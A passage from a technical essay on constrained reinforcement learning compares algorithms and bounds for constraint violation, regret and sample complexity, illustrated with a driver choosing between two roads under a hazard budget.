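Suppose the driver choosing between the two roads knows the dynamics, uses the exponential rule with $\eta = 0.01$ instead of PO-DB, and starts by taking each road with probability 0.5. The shortcut rate drifts up slightly until it passes 0.5, the high price pushes it back, and the cycle repeats every six episodes. The rate stays between 0.49 and 0.503, and total positive violation over 1,000 episodes is about 0.08. The price is 30 in one episode out of six and zero in the rest, for an average of 5. The price jumps while the policy barely moves, the reverse of OptDual-CMDP. This fits the essay's advice that the price should change faster than the policy.

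With one constraint and $SH$ combinations of state and step, the leading term of the violation bound is $SH^4\sqrt{AK}$. This is $H^2$ times OptCMDP's $SH^2\sqrt{AK}$, or 100 times larger for ten steps, but the algorithm never has to solve a linear program. The regret bound is larger still, by a factor of $1/\zeta$.

CPD-PO also needs the Slater margin as an input. An agent that knows only a lower bound on the margin can use that instead, but this raises the penalty weight and weakens the regret bound. Overestimating the margin is more dangerous because it can put that weight below $\lambda^*$, in which case the agent can increase its penalized reward by exceeding the budget.

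| Algorithm | Work in each episode | Needed in advance | Growth of positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Large linear program | Some allowed policy exists | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| OptDual-CMDP | Backward induction | Bound on the price | No guarantee |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluation of one policy | Bound on the price | No guarantee |
| OptAug-CMDP | Several rounds of backward induction | Baseline policy and its margin | $\sqrt{K}$ |
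| Damped primal-dual | Evaluation of one policy | Slater margin, for the theorem's settings | $K^{0.93}$ |
| CPD-PO | Small policy update | Slater margin | $\sqrt{K}$ |

The difference between the exponents matters a good deal if most episodes should be strictly safe. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent with a bound on positive violation can achieve this by aiming for a slightly lower budget. If positive violation is of order $K^{a}$ and the agent lowers the budget by $K^{(a-1)/2}$, the fraction of episodes over the true limit is at most of order $K^{(a-1)/2}$. For a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is about 3% when positive violation grows as $\sqrt{K}$ and about 61% when it grows as $K^{13/14}$.

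## How much more data does a constraint require?

Regret and violation measure what an agent loses while it learns. In a simulator, these losses harm nobody, so the main concern is sample complexity, the amount of data the agent needs before it can return a good policy. For a constrained problem, sample complexity depends heavily on whether the returned policy may exceed the budget slightly or not at all.

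### Two rates

The cleanest results assume a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state from the true dynamics for any state and action. The agent can try an action in any state without first having to reach that state, so it only has to solve an estimation problem and does not need to explore.

Vaswani and colleagues study this setting for processes that never end, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward received $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so the value of a policy is

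$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$ gives its cost. Since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, no total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. This number plays the part that the episode length $H$ plays in episodic problems. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 10.

The agent knows the rewards and costs but not the dynamics. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must return a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best allowed reward and meets the budget in the relaxed sense (over by at most $\varepsilon$) or the strict sense. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total number of samples required is

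$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The relaxed rate is the same as the best possible rate for unconstrained learning. No method can beat it in general, because an unconstrained problem is a constrained one with a budget too large to matter. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the strict rate.

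Strict feasibility therefore multiplies the data requirement by $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives:

| Slater margin $\zeta$ | Margin as a share of the largest possible total | Strict rate divided by relaxed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 |

The ratio depends only on the size of the margin relative to the largest total a policy could accumulate, not on the number of states or on $\varepsilon$.

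### Why a small tolerance is enough

Vaswani and colleagues use one algorithm for both goals, with different settings:

1. Draw the same number of samples for every state and action, and compute the observed frequencies $\hat P$.
2. Add a tiny random amount to each reward.
3. Replace the budget $\alpha$ with a slightly higher one for relaxed feasibility, or a slightly lower one for strict feasibility.
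4. Run the Lagrangian loop on the estimated model, rounding the multiplier to the nearest point on a fine grid after each update.
5. Return a mixture that picks one of the loop's policies at random.

For relaxed feasibility, the raised budget is $\alpha + \tfrac{3}{8}\varepsilon$. Suppose the samples determine the relevant policies' costs to within $\tfrac{3}{8}\varepsilon$. The best allowed policy truly costs at most $\alpha$, so its estimated cost is within the raised budget, and the planner can still choose it or something that looks better. The loop may overshoot the raised budget by $\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon$, and the returned policy may cost $\tfrac{3}{8}\varepsilon$ more than estimated. Its true cost is then at most

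$$\alpha + \tfrac{3}{8}\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon + \tfrac{3}{8}\varepsilon = \alpha + \varepsilon .$$

The margin $\zeta$ does not appear in this argument. The agent needs to know costs only about as accurately as rewards, and it can use the same samples to estimate both.

The raised budget adds slack, which keeps the multiplier in the estimated problem at most of order $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ even if the true margin is zero. Without that slack, a small margin could make the multiplier very large. With a multiplier of that size, the loop may need on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^4)$ rounds. This takes a lot of computation but no extra data, because every round reuses the same samples.

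In 2021, HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai proved a bound of order $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which Vaswani and colleagues describe as the best earlier result for a method that estimates the model. This bound is larger than the relaxed rate by a factor of $S$, or 100 for a problem with 100 states. The larger number of samples would be enough to estimate every entry of every transition distribution accurately, which is more than an agent needs to predict the value of a few policies.

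The grid and the random rewards remove the extra factor. Each multiplier on the grid defines one ordinary MDP, so the loop can only return policies from a finite list, and a guarantee for the whole list increases the number of samples needed by only a logarithmic factor. The random rewards make it very likely that every state in each of these MDPs has one action that is better than the others by a clear margin. Small changes in the estimates for one state and action then leave the policy unchanged, so the proof can treat the policy as nearly independent of any one pair's samples. Constraints normally prevent this. Vaswani and colleagues do not settle whether any solver for the estimated CMDP, such as the ordinary linear program, could achieve the same rate.

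If the agent also has to learn the rewards and the costs of $m$ constraints, the relaxed rate grows only by a factor of $\log(m+1)$.

### What exact compliance costs

For strict feasibility, the agent must plan with a lower budget, $\alpha - \Delta$, so that errors in its cost estimates cannot take the true cost above $\alpha$. The amount of data required follows in three steps.

First, lowering the budget by $\Delta$ loses up to $\lambda\Delta$ of reward, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the reward gained per unit of budget. Here $\lambda$ is measured at the lowered budget, because the reward curve gets steeper as the budget falls. The best allowed policy may also appear to use up to $\Delta$ more of the budget than it does, which can double the loss to $2\lambda\Delta$.

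Second, the multiplier can be as large as order $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, by the same argument that gave $H/\zeta$ for episodes. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, the agent needs $\Delta$ of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$.

Third, it needs enough samples to estimate costs to within $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Putting $\Delta$ into the relaxed rate gives

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2} = \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

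which is the strict rate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the permitted cost error is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the permitted loss of reward.

In the two-road example, overestimating both hazard probabilities by 0.01 reduced the driver's reward by a tenth when the margin was 0.1 and by half when it was 0.02. Padding both estimates by 0.02 has the same effect as lowering the budget by 0.02, and it doubles these losses. The shortcut rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 with the larger margin and from 1/6 to 0 with the smaller one.

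Both losses equal $\lambda\Delta$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is 5 in the first case and 8.3 in the second. The margin is five times smaller in the second case, but the multiplier is less than twice as large because the best allowed policy also earns less reward. The multiplier grows like $1/\zeta$ only if the reward at stake stays large as the margin shrinks.

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step choice between two actions. One earns the full reward and exceeds the budget by $\zeta$, while the other earns nothing and stays below it by $\zeta$. The best policy takes each action half the time, however small $\zeta$ is. Applied to the two roads, the shortcut has a hazard probability of $0.1 + \zeta$ and the slow road $0.1 - \zeta$, and the multiplier is $1/(2\zeta)$. The original example has $\zeta = 0.1$. With $\zeta = 0.02$, the multiplier is 25.

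The table below shows how precisely the driver must know each hazard probability to lose at most 0.05 of reward, and how many shortcut trips that takes. The trip counts use the textbook 95% interval for a single probability. In the relaxed rows, the driver may also exceed the budget by up to 0.05.

| Goal | Margin $\zeta$ | Permitted error in each estimate | Shortcut trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.1 | 0.025 | 1,000 |
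| Relaxed | 0.02 | 0.025 | 650 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.005 | 25,000 |
| Strict | 0.02 | 0.001 | 410,000 |

With the smaller margin, the relaxed driver needs slightly fewer trips, because the shortcut's hazard is rarer and its estimate fluctuates less. The strict driver needs about 16 times as many.

A small margin does not always mean that a problem needs this much data. The amount depends on the multiplier, and $\zeta$ only limits how large the multiplier can get. If the budget on the original roads were 0.25, the driver would always take the shortcut, and lowering the budget by up to 0.05 would not change that.

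The agent also needs to know $\zeta$ to decide how far to lower the budget. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate $\zeta$ to within 20% from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra samples. To do this, the agent ignores reward and looks for the policy with the lowest cost, starting with a coarse target precision and halving it until the estimated margin is at least nine times the precision. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the estimate takes about a hundredth of the samples that the strict rate requires.

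The strict rate also improved on earlier work. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that, in the units used here, a 2021 bound by Bai and colleagues has $(1-\gamma)^6$ in the denominator, compared with $(1-\gamma)^5$ for the strict rate. The bound was published with only $(1-\gamma)^2$ because Bai and colleagues had scaled all values to lie between 0 and 1.

### Why no method can avoid the extra data

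To show that a more complicated algorithm could not succeed with less data, Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of almost identical problems that a strict learner has to tell apart. All the problems have the same states, rewards and costs, and the agent knows the rewards and costs. They differ only in one transition probability, so any difficulty comes from the unknown dynamics.

The following version uses round numbers and is rewritten in terms of costs. It sets the discount factor to 0.9 and ignores the short path from the start to each machine. The agent picks one of $S + 1$ machines and decides whether to switch it on or take a safe alternative.

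A machine earns 1 per step at no cost until it breaks down, then earns nothing and costs 1 per step forever. Machine 0 has one setting, and each of the others has $A$ settings. Settings differ only in the probability that the machine keeps running for another step. The safe alternative earns nothing and costs 0.48 per step, for a discounted total of 4.8. The budget is 4.9, so the Slater margin is 0.1.

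In the base case, every setting of machines 1 to $S$ is ordinary, and machine 0 is slightly more reliable. In each of the $SA$ alternative cases, one setting of one other machine is slightly more reliable than machine 0.

| Setting | Probability of running on | Reward if always on | Cost if always on | Largest allowed share of the time on | Reward at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8889 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
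| Machine 0 | 0.8893 | 5.01 | 4.99 | 0.526 | 2.64 |
| Special | 0.8898 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 0.556 | 2.79 |

All the machines exceed the budget, so the agent has to mix each one with the safe alternative. An agent that used machine 0 and overlooked the special setting would lose 0.01 without the budget but 0.15 with it, because the special setting's slightly lower cost would have let it run a machine more often.

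An agent that must come within 0.1 of the best reward therefore needs to find the special setting if there is one, and it could be any of $SA$ settings. By the usual rule, the number of samples needed to distinguish a probability of 0.8889 from 0.8898 is of order

$$\frac{0.8889 \times 0.1111}{(0.0009)^2},$$

or more than 100,000 for each setting. An agent allowed to exceed the budget by 0.1, on the other hand, could leave any of the machines on all the time and would have nothing to find out.

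The formal proof compares how likely the same data are in the base case and in an alternative case where one setting is special. If a method samples that setting too rarely in the base case, the data it collects would be nearly as likely in the alternative case. The method would then too often give the base-case answer in the alternative case, where it is wrong, and its failure probability would exceed $\delta$. A method that works in every case must therefore sample all $SA$ settings often enough, even if it chooses its samples based on earlier ones.

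The same calculation gives the general rate. The relevant difference in cost is of order $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. It corresponds to a difference in transition probability of order $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon'$, and the variance of a single transition is of order $1-\gamma$. Each setting then needs about

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon'^2} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

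samples, and multiplying by $SA$ gives the strict rate. The theorem applies when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

### Learning from episodes instead of a simulator

An agent on a real road cannot ask what would happen in an arbitrary state. It has to drive there, and to get there it depends on the dynamics that it is trying to learn. Liu, Li and Yang show that in episodic problems, this does not make the rates worse. Their algorithm needs about

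$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes. The ratio is $(H/\zeta)^2$, the same as before with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

In every episode, the algorithm runs a Lagrangian loop with a rounded multiplier on a model with rewards raised and costs lowered to encourage exploration. It updates the estimated dynamics only when visits to some state-action pair have doubled, using only the data collected since the last update. This keeps the number of possible models small enough for the proof to cover them all. The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all episodes.

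For strict feasibility, the algorithm plans with a budget lowered by $\Delta = \zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, which costs at most $\varepsilon/2$ in reward per episode. If the loop runs for long enough, the remaining violation over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} - K\Delta .$$

The first term comes from exploring with optimistic cost estimates, and the second is the slack from the lowered budget. The slack grows faster and equals the first term when $K = SAH^3/\Delta^2 = 4SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which is four times the strict rate.

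This is a bound on net violation, so "strict" describes only the returned mixture. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\zeta = 1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on total excess rises to about 5 million units of cost over the first 100 million episodes and returns to zero only after 400 million. Actual violation may be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that any particular episode is safe.

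Liu, Li and Yang assume the agent knows the rewards and costs, though they say the results extend easily to unknown ones. Their algorithm also takes $\zeta$ as input. They mention a known safe policy with a known cost when discussing related work, but do not list one among the algorithm's inputs.

They call both rates near-optimal. For relaxed feasibility, this follows from an existing lower bound for unconstrained episodic learning, which is also of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For strict feasibility, they take the simulator bound of Vaswani and colleagues and replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$ to get $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. They note that a simulator can generate whole episodes, so an episodic method that beat this bound would also give a simulator method that beat it.

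The second step is sound, but the first needs more justification, because the simulator bound counts single transitions and the episodic bound counts episodes of $H$ transitions each. Dividing $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ transitions by $H$ gives only $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes. The missing factor of $H$ probably arises because the episodic dynamics can differ at every step, so the agent has $H$ times as many transition distributions to learn. The unconstrained rates of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions and $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes fit this explanation. However, Liu, Li and Yang state the conversion for constrained problems without deriving it.

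### Long-run averages

The same gap between the two goals appears in problems that never reset, such as the wireless sensor's. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study this case with a simulator in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*. Two quantities replace the episode length. One is a bound $W$ on the span, here for costs as well as rewards. The other is the transient time $B$, an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the process settles into states it keeps returning to.

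| Setting | What the rate counts | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator | Transitions | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ |
| Episodes | Episodes | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $(H/\zeta)^2$ |
| Long-run average, simulator | Transitions | $SA(B+W)/\varepsilon^2$ | $SA(B+W)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $1/\zeta^2$ |

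The three ratios agree when the margin is measured as a share of the largest possible value, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$, $H$ and 1 in the three settings. If the margin is 10% of that value, strict feasibility requires about 100 times as much data in all three.

The algorithm treats the long-run problem as a discounted one with $\gamma$ close to 1. For relaxed feasibility, it sets $1 - \gamma = \varepsilon/(16(B+W))$. Multiplying a discounted value by $1-\gamma$ then gives the long-run average to within $\varepsilon/16$. Inserting this $\gamma$ directly into the relaxed rate for discounted problems would give a bound of order $SA(B+W)/\varepsilon^3$. Wei and colleagues remove a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ from this bound by assuming a limit on how much the future value of each policy fluctuates from step to step.

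For methods that can choose their samples adaptively, they prove a lower bound of about $SAW/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples for strict feasibility. They prove the part of the bound that depends on $B$ only for methods that sample every state and action equally often. Wei, Li and Yang (2026) published a version of the paper under the same title at ICLR, and they claim in its abstract a matching lower bound without this restriction. The restricted result is safer to rely on, and it leaves open whether adaptive sampling could reduce the dependence on $B$. The factor $1/\zeta^2$ is unavoidable in either version.

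Exact compliance here also holds only in expectation, because the algorithm returns a mixture of deterministic policies, and the system draws one at the start and follows it forever. Suppose a sensor can run at high power, which exceeds the limit, or at low power, which stays below it by the same amount. A half-and-half mixture meets the limit exactly on average, but half of all sensors would run above it permanently.

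## What does it take never to break a constraint while learning?

A method that returns a strictly feasible policy may still have exceeded the budget many times while gathering its data. Better estimation alone is not enough to keep every episode within the budget with probability at least $1-\delta$, because the agent has no data in the first episode.

### The first trip

Suppose two roads look identical on the map. One never leads to the hazard, the other leads to it with probability 0.5, and the expected cost must not exceed a budget of 0.1. A driver takes the left road with probability $x$. If the left road is safe, the expected cost is $0.5(1-x)$, so staying within the budget requires $x \ge 0.8$. If the right road is safe, staying within the budget requires $x \le 0.2$.

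No value of $x$ satisfies both conditions, and the driver cannot tell the two cases apart before the first trip. Choosing $x$ at random does not guarantee safety either. The probabilities of drawing a value of at least 0.8 and one of at most 0.2 add up to no more than 1, so in at least one of the cases the first trip is safe with probability at most one half. A safe policy exists in both cases, with a Slater margin of 0.1, but the driver has to know one before the first trip to guarantee that it is safe.

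Stradi and colleagues credit Bernasconi and others (2022) with the general result that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both keep every episode safe with high probability and have regret that grows more slowly than $K$. This is true even in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state where the agent picks a single action per episode.

The usual remedy is to give the agent a baseline policy that it knows to be safe, with some margin below the constraint's limit. Suppose the driver knows that the slow road has a hazard probability of exactly 0.1, which uses the whole budget, while the shortcut's could be anything from 0 to 1. Taking the shortcut at any positive rate might exceed the budget, so a safe driver never tries it. If the shortcut is harmless, the driver never finds out and loses 1 unit of reward on every trip.

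If the baseline's average cost is below the budget of 0.1 by a margin $d$, the driver can experiment from the first day. Even if the shortcut always led to the hazard, taking it on a fraction $x$ of trips would give an average cost of $(1-x)(0.1-d) + x$, which is within the budget as long as $x \le d/(0.9+d)$. A margin of 0.1 allows one trip in 10 on the shortcut, and a margin of 0.01 allows one in 91.

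### Hopeful about reward, cautious about cost

Liu and colleagues turned this assumption into an algorithm for unknown dynamics, OptPess-LP. It plans with the observed frequencies $\hat P$ and moves all uncertainty into the rewards and costs, as OptCMDP-bonus does. The difference is that it raises the estimated costs instead of lowering them. With $u_h(s,a) = \sqrt{Z/\max\{1, n_h(s,a)\}}$ and $Z = \ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)$, the planner uses

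$$\bar r_h = \hat r_h + \Big(1 + SH + \frac{4H(1+SH)}{d}\Big)u_h, \qquad \bar c_h = \hat c_h + (1+SH)\,u_h .$$

In each episode, OptPess-LP first computes the baseline's expected cost under $\hat P$ and $\bar c$. If that cost is at least $\alpha - d/2$, it runs the baseline. Otherwise, it solves the ordinary linear program for the policy with the highest expected reward under $\bar r$ among those whose expected cost under $\bar c$ is at most $\alpha$. The program has a solution in this case because the baseline meets that limit. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the true expected cost of every policy that meets the limit is also within the budget.

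The reward bonus is much larger than the cost bonus because it has to offset the reward that can be lost by inflating the costs. Inflated costs can exclude the best allowed policy from the set. Suppose that policy's inflated cost exceeds the budget by $e$. Mixing in the baseline with a weight of at most $2e/d$ brings the inflated cost back within the budget, because the baseline's own inflated cost is at least $d/2$ below it. The mixture loses at most $2eH/d$ of reward, and the last term of the reward bonus covers this loss. The planner therefore still overestimates the reward it can get and keeps exploring.

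For the two roads, with three states, two steps and a margin of 0.1, the cost bonus is $7u$ and the reward bonus is $567u$. With bonuses this large, a driver who plans ten million trips with $\delta = 0.05$ has to take the slow road about two million times in the baseline phase before its inflated cost falls below 0.05. The driver gives up about one million units of reward in this phase. After it ends, the untried shortcut still has an inflated cost of about 35, although a trip can never cost more than 1, so the driver can take it only about once in 700 trips.

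With high probability, OptPess-LP has no violation and regret of order

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{d} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{d,d^2\}} .$$

Two later algorithms follow the same approach and improve the bound. Bura and colleagues published DOPE in 2022, short for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". Yu and colleagues followed in 2025 with DOPE+, in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism*. According to Zuo and Stradi, in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, DOPE improved the dependence on the number of states and DOPE+ the dependence on the episode length. With one constraint, the DOPE+ bound is

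$$\frac{H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}}{d} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{d^2} .$$

With 100 states and 10 steps, its first term is about 32 times smaller than that of OptPess-LP. The second term is the same in both for margins up to 1. With 10 actions and a margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term stays larger than the first for about 100 trillion episodes. Both terms grow as the margin shrinks, so a driver with a barely safe baseline gets a much weaker guarantee.

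### Mixing in the baseline

OptPess-LP uses its first phase to confirm from data that the baseline is safe, even though the agent is given this information at the start. S-OPS, Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for agents that know a safe policy, uses the baseline's stated cost directly and can explore from the first episode.

S-OPS keeps a candidate policy, which it picks optimistically. After each episode it shifts the candidate a little towards actions that have earned more reward, then moves it to the nearest point in the optimistic estimate of the allowed set. The candidate may be over the budget, so S-OPS computes a pessimistic cost $w$ for it from the data. At the start of the next episode it tosses a weighted coin and runs either the baseline or the candidate for the whole episode. With $c_0 = \alpha - d$ for the baseline's stated cost, the probability of running the baseline is

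$$\theta = \frac{w - \alpha}{w - c_0} \quad \text{if } w > \alpha, \qquad \theta = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

This makes the worst-case cost of the mixture $\theta c_0 + (1-\theta)w = \alpha$. With several constraints, S-OPS computes $\theta$ for each and uses the largest.

Take the driver who knows that the shortcut's hazard probability lies between 0.15 and 0.25, with the hazard-free slow road as the baseline. The optimistic candidate takes the shortcut at a rate of $2/3$. Its pessimistic cost is $0.25 \times 2/3 = 1/6$, so

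$$\theta = \frac{1/6 - 0.1}{1/6 - 0} = 0.4 .$$

The driver runs the candidate with probability 0.6 and so takes the shortcut on $0.6 \times 2/3 = 40\%$ of trips. The true expected cost is 0.08.

That is the same rate as the fully pessimistic driver's, because with two roads every policy lies on the line between the candidate and the baseline. In larger problems, the best pessimistic policy may lie off that line. Finding it is computationally hard, so S-OPS searches only along the line.

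A smaller stated margin means more trips on the baseline. Here the slow road is still free of hazards, but the driver knows only an upper limit on its cost:

| Stated cost of the slow road | Margin $d$ | Probability of running the baseline | Overall shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

To compute $w$ in a general problem, S-OPS finds the highest plausible probability of each state and action separately, multiplies it by the upper cost estimate and adds up the results. This estimate is cautious but loose, because the separate maximums may not be possible together. For a driver who always takes the shortcut, the highest plausible probabilities of the hazard state and the clear state are 0.25 and 0.85, which add up to 1.1, so no single set of dynamics could produce both. S-OPS therefore caps $w$ at $H$, the largest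 cost an episode can have. Before any data arrive, $w = H$, and in the two-road example the driver runs the candidate on one trip in 20.

The guarantee covers the expected cost averaged over the coin toss that picks the policy. In the worked example, the candidate policy's true expected cost is 0.133, which is over the budget, and the driver uses that policy on 60% of trips even though positive violation is zero. Such a guarantee makes sense if the budget limits the average rate of harm across many trips. It is less convincing if a regulator wants to inspect the policy that a car is running today.

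### Why regret grows with $1/d$

S-OPS was the first of these safe methods to allow rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. In this setting, regret is measured against the best single allowed policy in hindsight. The original analysis bounded regret by order $\sqrt{K}/\min\{d,d^2\}$. Zuo and Stradi later showed that the same algorithm achieves $\sqrt{K}/d$, ignoring terms at most polylogarithmic in $K$.

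Their improvement comes from rearranging the mixing rule:

$$\theta\, d = (1-\theta)(w-\alpha).$$

The left side measures how often the agent falls back on the baseline, which lowers its reward. The right side is the candidate's apparent excess over the budget, weighted by the probability of running the candidate. Running the candidate produces the data that reduce this excess, so the weighted excess adds up to only order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, and total use of the baseline is at most of order $\sqrt{K}/d$. The earlier proof replaced the weight with its smallest possible value, $d/H$, which introduced a second factor of $1/d$.

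### Starting without a baseline

An agent that knows no safe policy can still limit its constraint violations. CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, uses its early episodes to find a safe baseline policy and then runs S-OPS with it. During the search it ignores reward and runs two learning algorithms. One picks policies to reduce violation, while the other shifts weight towards whichever constraint those policies have satisfied least well. CV-OPS adds up the observed slack on the worst constraint and ends the search once the total is too large to be explained by chance or the two algorithms' errors.

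The new baseline is a random choice among the policies tried so far. With high probability, its margin is at least the algorithm's estimate, which is at least $\zeta/2$. After the search, no episode breaks the constraints, so total positive violation is at most $H$ times the length of the search, however long learning continues.

The proof bounds that length by order $1/\zeta^4$, so the bound is 625 times as large for a margin of 0.02 as for a margin of 0.1. The fourth power seems to be an artefact of the proof, which replaces $\sqrt{t \ln t}$ with the larger $t^{3/4}$. Solving the original inequality more carefully gives order $1/\zeta^2$ times a logarithm.

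Liu and colleagues propose a different method, OptPess-PrimalDual, for an agent that knows some policy satisfies the constraint with margin $d$ but not which policy does. It runs a Lagrangian loop with optimistic costs and a budget lowered by an amount that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$ as the episode number $k$ grows. The lower budget makes the Lagrange multiplier rise faster early on, so net violation stays below a constant. That constant can be very large. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, the bound is about a trillion units of cost, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The bound also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, unlike the bound for CV-OPS.

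### Searching safely for a better baseline

The baseline's margin may be much smaller than the largest margin available. Suppose the driver knows only a familiar road with a hazard probability of 0.09, so $d = 0.01$. The slow road, which the driver has never tried, has no hazard, so $\zeta = 0.1$. S-OPS would run the candidate from the worked example 13% of the time with the familiar road as the baseline, and 60% of the time with the slow road.

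Before 2026, the best upper bound for this setting depended on $d$, while the lower bound of Stradi and colleagues depended on $\zeta$. Zuo and Stradi close the gap with MA-OPS ("margin-adaptive optimistic policy search"), which looks for a better baseline while keeping every episode safe. The search ignores reward and repeats these steps:

1. Find the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable plausible dynamics and costs. This gives an upper estimate $\bar\zeta$ of the true Slater margin.
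2. If $2d \ge \bar\zeta$, keep the original baseline and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the policy's margin under the least favourable plausible dynamics and costs. Call it $\underline\zeta$.
4. If $2\underline\zeta \ge \bar\zeta$, adopt the policy as the new baseline and stop.
5. Otherwise, mix the policy with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule, and toss the coin each episode until the new policy gets a turn. Add that episode to the data and return to step 1.

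Whichever way the search ends, the baseline has a known margin of at least $\zeta/2$, because $\bar\zeta$ is never below $\zeta$ when the confidence bounds hold. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the remaining episodes.

The length of the search follows from the gap between $\bar\zeta$ and $\underline\zeta$. While the search continues, the gap is larger than $\zeta/2$. But the gaps over $n$ exploratory episodes add up to at most $C\sqrt{n}$, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. Together these give

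$$\frac{n\zeta}{2} < C\sqrt{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n < \frac{4C^2}{\zeta^2},$$

and the gaps add up to less than $2C^2/\zeta$ in total.

Most of the search may be spent running the baseline until the coin selects an exploratory episode. By the mixing rule, the expected number of baseline episodes before each exploratory one is at most the gap divided by $d$. The total number of baseline episodes is therefore of order $C^2/(d\zeta)$. Since $d$ is at most $\zeta$, this is at least as large as the bound on the exploratory episodes. In the driver's case it is ten times as large. Searching safely requires these additional episodes, whereas simply trying the other roads would not.

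Overall, with high probability, MA-OPS never exceeds the budget and has regret of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{d\zeta},$$

leaving out the dependence on states, actions and steps. A small initial margin no longer multiplies the part that grows with $K$. It only lengthens the search. The omitted factors are large, however. With $S$ states, $C^2$ is of order $S^2AH^4$, so with 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, $d = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 1$, the bound on the search is about 10 billion episodes before constants and logarithms.

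### Why zero violation costs reward

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve the bound's dependence on $K$, $d$ and $\zeta$ by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a separate pair of nearly identical problems for each term of the bound.

The term $\sqrt{K}/\zeta$ comes from uncertainty about whether the best action is slightly over the budget. Suppose the shortcut's hazard probability is either 0.1 or 0.10125, while the slow road has no hazard. The driver should always take the shortcut if the probability is 0.1, but must take the slow road on at least 1.2% of trips to stay within the budget if it is 0.10125.

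Over 10,000 trips, the observed hazard frequency has a standard error of about 0.003, more than twice the difference between the two cases. A driver who must be safe in both therefore has to take the slow road on about 1.2% of trips, which wastes about 123 units of reward if the hazard probability is really 0.1. With a Slater margin of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the slow road helps less, so the driver needs it on 5.9% of trips and wastes about 588 units. A million trips would be enough to distinguish these two probabilities, but not two that were ten times closer. Staying safe in both of those cases would waste about 1,250 units over the million trips, even with a margin of 0.1.

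Stradi and colleagues had already used a similar pair to show that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ must have regret of order $\sqrt{K}/\zeta$ on some problem. This bound applies to CV-OPS, but not to algorithms that permit violation of order $\sqrt{K}$. In the example, a driver using such an algorithm could always take the shortcut and exceed the budget by at most 12.5 units of cost over 10,000 trips.

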